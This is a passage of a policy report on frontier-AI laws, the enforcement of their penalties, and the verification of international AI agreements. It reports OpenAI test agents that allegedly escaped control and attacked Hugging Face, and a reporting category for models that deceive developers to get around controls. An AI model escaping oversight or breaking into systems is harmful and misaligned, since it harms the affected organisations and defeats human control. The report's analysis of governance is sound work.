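| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California, but the framework must be detailed | Yes, with the company's own framework | None | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Illinois SB 315, framework and audit duties from 2028 | As in California, plus a redacted audit report | Yes, with the company's own framework | Annual independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
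| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, enforceable since August 2026 | Summaries where necessary; full documents go to the AI Office | Yes, with the Act; the Code is voluntary | The Commission can test models; the Code calls for outside evaluators | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| California SB 813, 2025 text | None | Only for companies that seek certification | Voluntary | Loss of certification |
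| California AB 1405, 2025 text | None for developers | Rules for auditors only | None for developers | None for developers |

### How much the fines could deter

The Business Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million, the maximum fine under SB 53, about every 13 minutes. Even for the smallest company that the law treats as a large developer, with annual revenue just over $500 million, the maximum fine is only 0.2 percent of that revenue.

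Suppose OpenAI's framework required it to delay a model by a week, and the delay cost it 2 percent of that week's revenue, or about $15 million. If the company weighed only the money, a $1 million fine would not persuade it to delay, even if it was certain to be caught. The EU's maximum fine on the same revenue would be $1.2 billion, so a 1.3 percent chance of paying it would outweigh the cost of the delay. But regulators rarely impose the maximum for a first offence. If the fine was a tenth of the maximum, the chance of paying it would have to be about 13 percent to outweigh that cost.

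State penalties could add up because they apply per violation, but none of the three state laws defines how to count violations of a framework. A company that skipped a required test on ten models might have committed ten violations or a single continuing violation. Even ten maximum fines under SB 53 would total less than the cost of the week's delay in this example.

If a court finds that a company broke its own safety rules, the company may lose customers and investors on top of paying a fine. People harmed by its models will also find it easier to argue that it was negligent. The resulting losses could be far greater than a $1 million fine, although nobody can estimate them reliably until a court has made such a finding. The state laws may therefore deter companies more by publicly establishing what happened than by fining them. For duties that cost little to meet, such as publishing a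 report on time, the fine alone is probably enough to make companies comply.

### The incentive to promise less

Suppose one developer promises in its framework to stop training at a certain threshold, and another promises only to consider stopping. If both reach the threshold and continue training, the first has violated SB 53 by breaking its framework and may have to pay a penalty, while the second has not broken its framework. This gives the first developer a legal reason to adopt the second's weaker wording.

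There is some evidence that companies have responded this way. In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. But fear of penalties was not among the three main reasons it gave. It had also narrowed a security standard in May 2025, four months before California enacted the law. Competition explains both changes at least as well, so the timing is only weak evidence that the law caused Anthropic to drop the pledge.

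In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy that could go beyond the law. Separating the two lets a company make ambitious promises without turning each one into a legal duty, which may be better than not making them. But the promises outsiders care about most may then be the ones no court will enforce. The attorney general could still argue that the voluntary policy also counts as a framework under SB 53, because the law defines the term broadly as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks.

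Legal backing sets a minimum for what a framework must contain. Under SB 53, a company's framework must cover all ten topics, so publishing an empty one would not avoid liability. If the company makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. These rules stop a company from quietly deleting its thresholds, but SB 53 lets the company decide how strict to be, which means it can still set them too high for any model to reach. Because of the 30-day window, a company could also change a rule and release a model before publishing the change. A court would have to decide which version applied in the meantime.

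The EU's minimum is firmer because a developer there must assess and reduce systemic risks however weak its own framework is. The Commission would still have to prove that the developer's safeguards were inadequate, which is harder than proving that it missed its own deadline.

American fines are small, which limits how well they deter companies from breaking the promises in their frameworks. But a $1 million penalty also gives companies little reason to rewrite those frameworks to promise less. If a state raised the fine to a percentage of revenue without also setting minimum standards, companies would have a much stronger reason both to keep their promises and to make fewer of them.

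### Enforcement so far

No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known, and the New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for only about four months and does not appear to have done so.

In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by breaking its own safety framework. OpenAI had treated its new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as "High" risk in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or undermining human control, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, and that it had no evidence this model could. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous. No public ruling or penalty has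 followed, so the disagreement remains unsettled. The dispute shows how vague wording can protect a company even when the law requires it to follow its framework.

California's first big case against a frontier developer over these risks relies on older laws. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how strictly it controlled its tests, and that it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face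 Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

SB 53's incident reporting rules fit the attack on Hugging Face poorly. Three of its four categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. The attack did not obviously meet that test. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The 15-day reporting deadline starts only when a company discovers an incident, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. A developer that monitors its models badly may therefore have longer to report.

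The unfair competition claim avoids some of these difficulties, because Bonta can rely on what OpenAI told the public without proving that it broke its framework. The fines are smaller still. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants $2,500 from each of the two named defendants for each violation. OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations, the fines would total $400,000, but it might count them another way, such as by the number of people misled. The state also wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and either could cost the company far more.

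The case also shows how hard it can be to get evidence from a company after an incident. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) says Bonta's office served the subpoena at the end of September. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that his complaint accuses the company of replying with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI points to the technical and independent reports it has published. A court can force a company to hand over documents, but this may take months, whereas an auditor with a legal right of access could ask for them before an incident.

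Others are asking courts to impose checks that lawmakers have not. Florida's attorney general has sought a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless a third party oversees it, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. On 12 November, a coalition of online safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI companies to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Such groups cannot collect penalties under California's SB 53 because only the state's attorney general can.

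The state laws may also change before anyone tests them fully. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state in August to make it tougher. President Trump, by contrast, signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but Congress could override one, and SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. If Congress did so, companies could drop their frameworks unless it imposed a similar duty.

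## How could governments check one another's AI commitments?

The right check depends on what a government would gain by cheating. A member of the African Union or ASEAN that falls behind on a regional framework often lacks money or staff, and it gains little by hiding this. A light review to find the gaps, along with funding to help close them, may be enough. But a country that secretly broke a limit on its most powerful AI systems could gain a large advantage over its rivals, so those rivals would want evidence that the country could not fake.

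### A light review for regional frameworks

The Lowy Institute has called for a regional review mechanism in ASEAN but has not specified the details. The scheme below borrows from reviews in other fields and could serve either organisation.

A review could start with about twelve questions that have definite answers. In Africa, reviewers could ask how much the government spent on AI from this year's budget, and whether a named body has full-time staff for it. In ASEAN, they could ask whether officials applied the Guide to their last ten software purchases. Several questions should concern results, so that a government cannot score well just by passing laws. The questions should also stay the same throughout a round so that scores are comparable. If ASEAN members' answers become more similar, the Guide may be turning into a common standard. Growing differences may mean that members are following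 the EU, the United States or China instead, which the Lowy Institute considers a real possibility.

The government answers the questions and attaches proof, such as the relevant page of the budget. Four reviewers from other member states then visit for a week to check the documents and talk to the national auditor, local companies and the government's critics. To discourage favours, no reviewer should come from a country that the host will review in the same round.

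The organisers score each question as met, partly met, not met or not shown, and publish the scores. "Not shown" separates missing evidence from proven failure. The government can publish a reply but cannot change the score.

Finally, a fund offers money to close specific gaps, such as salaries for technical staff at a regulator that has none. This could reward governments for leaving gaps open, so the fund could pay half in advance and half when a follow-up confirms the improvement.

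Existing reviews give a rough idea of the work involved. Financial Action Task Force visits usually last about two weeks, and visits for WHO's external evaluations last about one. Both cover far more than twelve questions. Lawyers Hub used fewer than two researchers per country to score 80 indicators. A government would need much longer than the few hours a company spends on the OECD's form, because it would have to collect documents from several ministries. The figures below are estimates informed by these examples, not records from an actual scheme.

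| Step | Who does the work | Working days per country |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Government officials | 30 |
| Visit, with preparation and writing | Four reviewers, ten days each | 40 |
| Hosting the visit | Government officials | 10 |
| Score, reply and publication | Central staff | 15 |
| Follow-up a year later | Central staff | 5 |
| **Total** | | **100** |

Writing and testing the questions might take another 200 days, but only once. If the African Union reviewed its 55 members over five years, it would carry out 11 reviews a year. These would take 1,100 working days a year, or about five full-time people, only one of them on the central staff. ASEAN could review its 11 members in three years with the equivalent of fewer than two full-time people.

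The reviews would cost much less than fixing the problems reviewers find. If each reviewer's travel cost $4,000, 11 visits would cost $176,000 a year. Grants of $500,000 to each of those 11 countries would cost $5.5 million, about 30 times as much. Each grant would make little difference to Kenya's billion-dollar strategy, but it could pay for a small team to run part of it. Without the grants, the reviews would mostly repeat what poor governments already know.

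In Africa, the African Peer Review Mechanism is the most natural host for these reviews because it already runs similar ones, although not every African Union member belongs to it. A short questionnaire would help with its delays. ASEAN could use one of its existing working groups, with one or two staff at its secretariat. UNESCO could lend both organisations people who have worked on its readiness assessments.

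The scheme would have little effect on a government that has money but no interest in the framework, because it would not need the grant. Since ASEAN prefers to decide by consensus, one reluctant member could also block publication for everyone. Willing members could start on their own, but this would provide no information about the countries that stayed out.

### What rivals would have to establish

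*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025), a University of Oxford report, argues that the political feasibility of an international AI agreement can depend on whether states can verify it. A government is unlikely to hold back its best AI systems if it suspects a rival is secretly going ahead.

The most detailed plan for such checks is *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that had not yet been formally peer reviewed. It covers only work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months, including training the most powerful models and running them for large numbers of users.

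Under the plan, each country confidentially declares its large computing clusters and what it does with them. The other side then has to establish four things:

- The declared work took place as described.
- That work followed the rules.
- The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
- The country has no undeclared data centres.

A country that wants to cheat has to get past only one of these checks and will choose the weakest. Suppose inspectors would catch 90 percent of false declarations but only 30 percent of hidden data centres. The country would then build a hidden data centre, and the chance of catching it would be 30 percent.

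### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent verification methods, which they call layers. Each could in principle be enough to verify compliance on its own, so one can back up another.

| Layer | What it could detect | How it would protect secrets | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Which model and data a chip worked on | The chip runs an agreed test and releases only the result | Limited versions exist, but are probably hackable |
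| Network taps | Data passing between chips that does not fit the declared work | Both sides inspect the devices and limit what they can transmit | Needs research; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors, such as power meters | More computing than the declared work requires | As for network taps; a jointly guarded cluster analyses the readings | Needs research, especially on interpreting the readings |
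| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that employees know about | Staff report privately and only on agreed subjects | Could start soon |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts and accidental admissions | Inspectors keep to agreed questions | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Any violation, including hidden sites | Little protection, since spies look for secrets | Already exists |

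The chip-based layer relies on two features. Secure boot restricts a chip to approved system software, which could record what the chip does and sign the record with a key the owner cannot read. Confidential computing lets one side run a test on the other side's model without either seeing the other's data. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy technology.

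Chips give the clearest view of the work, but they are hard to secure against a hostile government. Baker and colleagues point out that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Hardware flaws are usually permanent, so a country might have to replace the affected chips. Replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Taps and sensors avoid part of this problem because engineers can add them to existing chips and design them mainly for security. But inspectors could only infer what a chip is doing from these outside measurements, so a small violation could fall within the margin of error. Precise measurements might also require making and installing millions of devices, one for every chip.

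The two countries could analyse the results on a shared, guarded cluster. The inspecting country would supply and secure the computers, since its main worry would be tampering. The inspected country, more worried about leaks, would control the building and make sure that only an agreed amount of information left it.

Methods that rely on people need little new technology. A frontier model has many potential witnesses. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper listed 287 contributors, and Google DeepMind's Gemini paper listed 1,254. But a government could confine a violation to a small, closely watched team. Baker and colleagues suggest regular meetings between employees and inspectors, so that a government could not easily keep a potential whistleblower away from the inspectors. Even so, an employee in a repressive country would take a serious risk by talking.

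Their list of unsolved problems gives an order of work but no dates. Researchers would build and test the devices, expert attackers would try to defeat them, and factories would then produce them. According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), some hardware methods could be ready quickly, while others might need several years of research. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) found that international proposals still depended on tools that did not exist in a reliable enough form, such as meters inside chips and mathematical proof of how a company trained a model.

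Progress continues on individual parts of verification. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for example, proposes a way to record the data going in and out of a cluster when neither side trusts the other's processors. The record would provide raw evidence of how a country used its chips, but inspectors would still need a way to tell from it whether the country had followed the rules.

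### Checking a limit on a training run

Suppose two countries agree that neither will use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, the figure at which California's law starts to apply. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 100,000 chips will reach the limit in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days:

100,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 2,500,000 = 10^26

One country declares a run of 29 days but wants to train for 58. It could try to hide the extra training in several ways:

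| How the country cheats | What might miss it | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| It describes the second 29 days as weather simulation | A simple power meter, because both tasks can keep the chips busy | Repeating parts of the simulation; network taps |
| It alters the chips' software so that they record no work after day 29 | The chips' own records | Power meters |
| It does the extra training in a hidden data centre | All the equipment in the declared data centres | Tracking chips from the factory; employees; intelligence |

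Inspectors would check the weather simulation by rerunning random parts of it on the guarded cluster. If the country had been training a model instead, it would have no genuine simulation results to compare with the reruns. It might invent some, and Baker and colleagues say researchers still need better tests for such fakes.

A hidden data centre is harder to find, but inspectors could check whether chips are missing from where they are registered. Suppose a country has 2 million chips on a complete register and has moved 100,000 of them, or 5 percent, to a secret site. If inspectors choose 60 registered chips at random and ask to see them, they have about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one that is missing. This works only if the register includes every chip, so inspectors would need access to the factories and some way to trace chips sold before the agreement.

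Combining layers can raise the chance of detection considerably. Suppose, using invented numbers, that tracking had a 60 percent chance of exposing the hidden site, employees 40 percent and intelligence 50 percent. If the layers fail independently, the chance that all three would miss it is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 12 percent. But a government that can silence its engineers may also be good at hiding from spies, in which case the chance of missing the site would be higher.

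### Small data centres and cheaper training

A country could spread its training over many small data centres, which are harder to find by satellite than one large one. Baker and colleagues think that tracking chips and talking to employees could still work, because the total number of chips and people would remain large. But most of their verification layers would not reliably catch a country that ran a dangerous model on a few dozen chips. A limit on training can reduce the number of dangerous models but cannot control what happens to each copy.

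Efficiency gains are a more fundamental problem, because a fixed limit on operations becomes less restrictive as methods improve. If the number of operations needed to reach the same ability halved each year, a model that required 100,000 chips for 29 days would require only 12,500 for the same time three years later. Baker and colleagues accept that verification probably cannot prevent violations indefinitely. They see it as a way to understand the newest abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

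In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a pause in frontier AI. The world's computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the later a country secretly resumes work, the faster it can reach the frozen frontier and the less time the other country has to respond. In Gan's model, cooperation is possible as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs neither country more than it gains from cooperating. If both countries do matching safety research and can verify it, this condition holds until about month 25. If monitoring costs half as much, it holds until about month 32. These figures depend heavily on the model's assumptions, but they suggest that reducing the cost of monitoring could keep cooperation possible for longer.

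Governments could slow the efficiency gains by restricting the research behind them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how they might check compliance. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and few people can currently advance the frontier, so inspectors would have a limited number of places and people to watch. But AI systems may soon do much of this research, which would leave fewer people to interview and fewer potential whistleblowers.

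### Spying and unwilling governments

A device that monitors a rival's chips could also be used to steal the rival's AI models or sabotage its data centre. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides use the same simple, open designs, keep the devices off the internet and take random ones apart. They also note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. But a base's location is much less useful to a rival than a copy of an AI model, which the rival could use immediately. The safeguards would have to be very good before either government let such devices near its best systems.

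The largest obstacle may be that powerful governments do not want an agreement. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a technology as a trap. American leaders have doubts too. When asked about pausing dangerous AI development, Vice President Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too. Verification could ease that worry, but it would not persuade a government that thinks it can win the race.

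Baker and colleagues suggest using export controls to keep AI chips in countries that cooperate, but this could make the distrust worse. China already regards such controls as an attempt to hold it back, and the US Commerce Department tightened them further on 16 November 2026. China is also developing its own chips, so an agreement that tracked only American ones would miss a growing share of its computing power.

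Punishing a violation would also be hard, because nobody can shut down a great power's data centre without risking a war. The most credible threat is probably that the other country will stop complying too. That might deter a country that values the agreement, but not one that expects to be far ahead by the time anyone notices.

### The talks between the United States and China

The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) traces the two countries' talks on AI to a 2023 meeting in California. When a large American delegation went to Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese side dismissed the Americans' worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls, but that November the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing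 the talks until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both countries.

The US and China held their first AI dialogue under Trump in September 2026, as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, they announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that China's foreign ministry said the next round would take place in November. There is no clear public sign that a separate round took place, although Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November.

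Verification does not appear to be on the agenda of the US-China AI dialogue as of December 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Sharing methods could help each country test its own models, but it would not let either check the other's results.

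Bessent also said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The agreement would be very hard to verify because an attack that a person ordered can look the same from outside as one that software ordered. Even an officer who approves every machine recommendation would technically satisfy it.

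On 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), he did not explain what they would require or when the two sides would negotiate them. He has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which makes an international inspectorate unlikely while he is president.

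The incident channel is the most practical part of the plan. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. He expects that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country could be one trigger. The channel would rely on each government's own reports, but the affected country could sometimes check them. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, China might find the traces itself and would know whether the US government had warned it. China couldn't check in this way for an incident that stayed inside the American company.

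Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September summit's modest results may be close to the most that current relations between the two countries allow. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. Even if they are not ready to limit AI, their governments could jointly test network taps and power meters on ordinary chips running a publicly available model, which would not require either side to reveal secrets.
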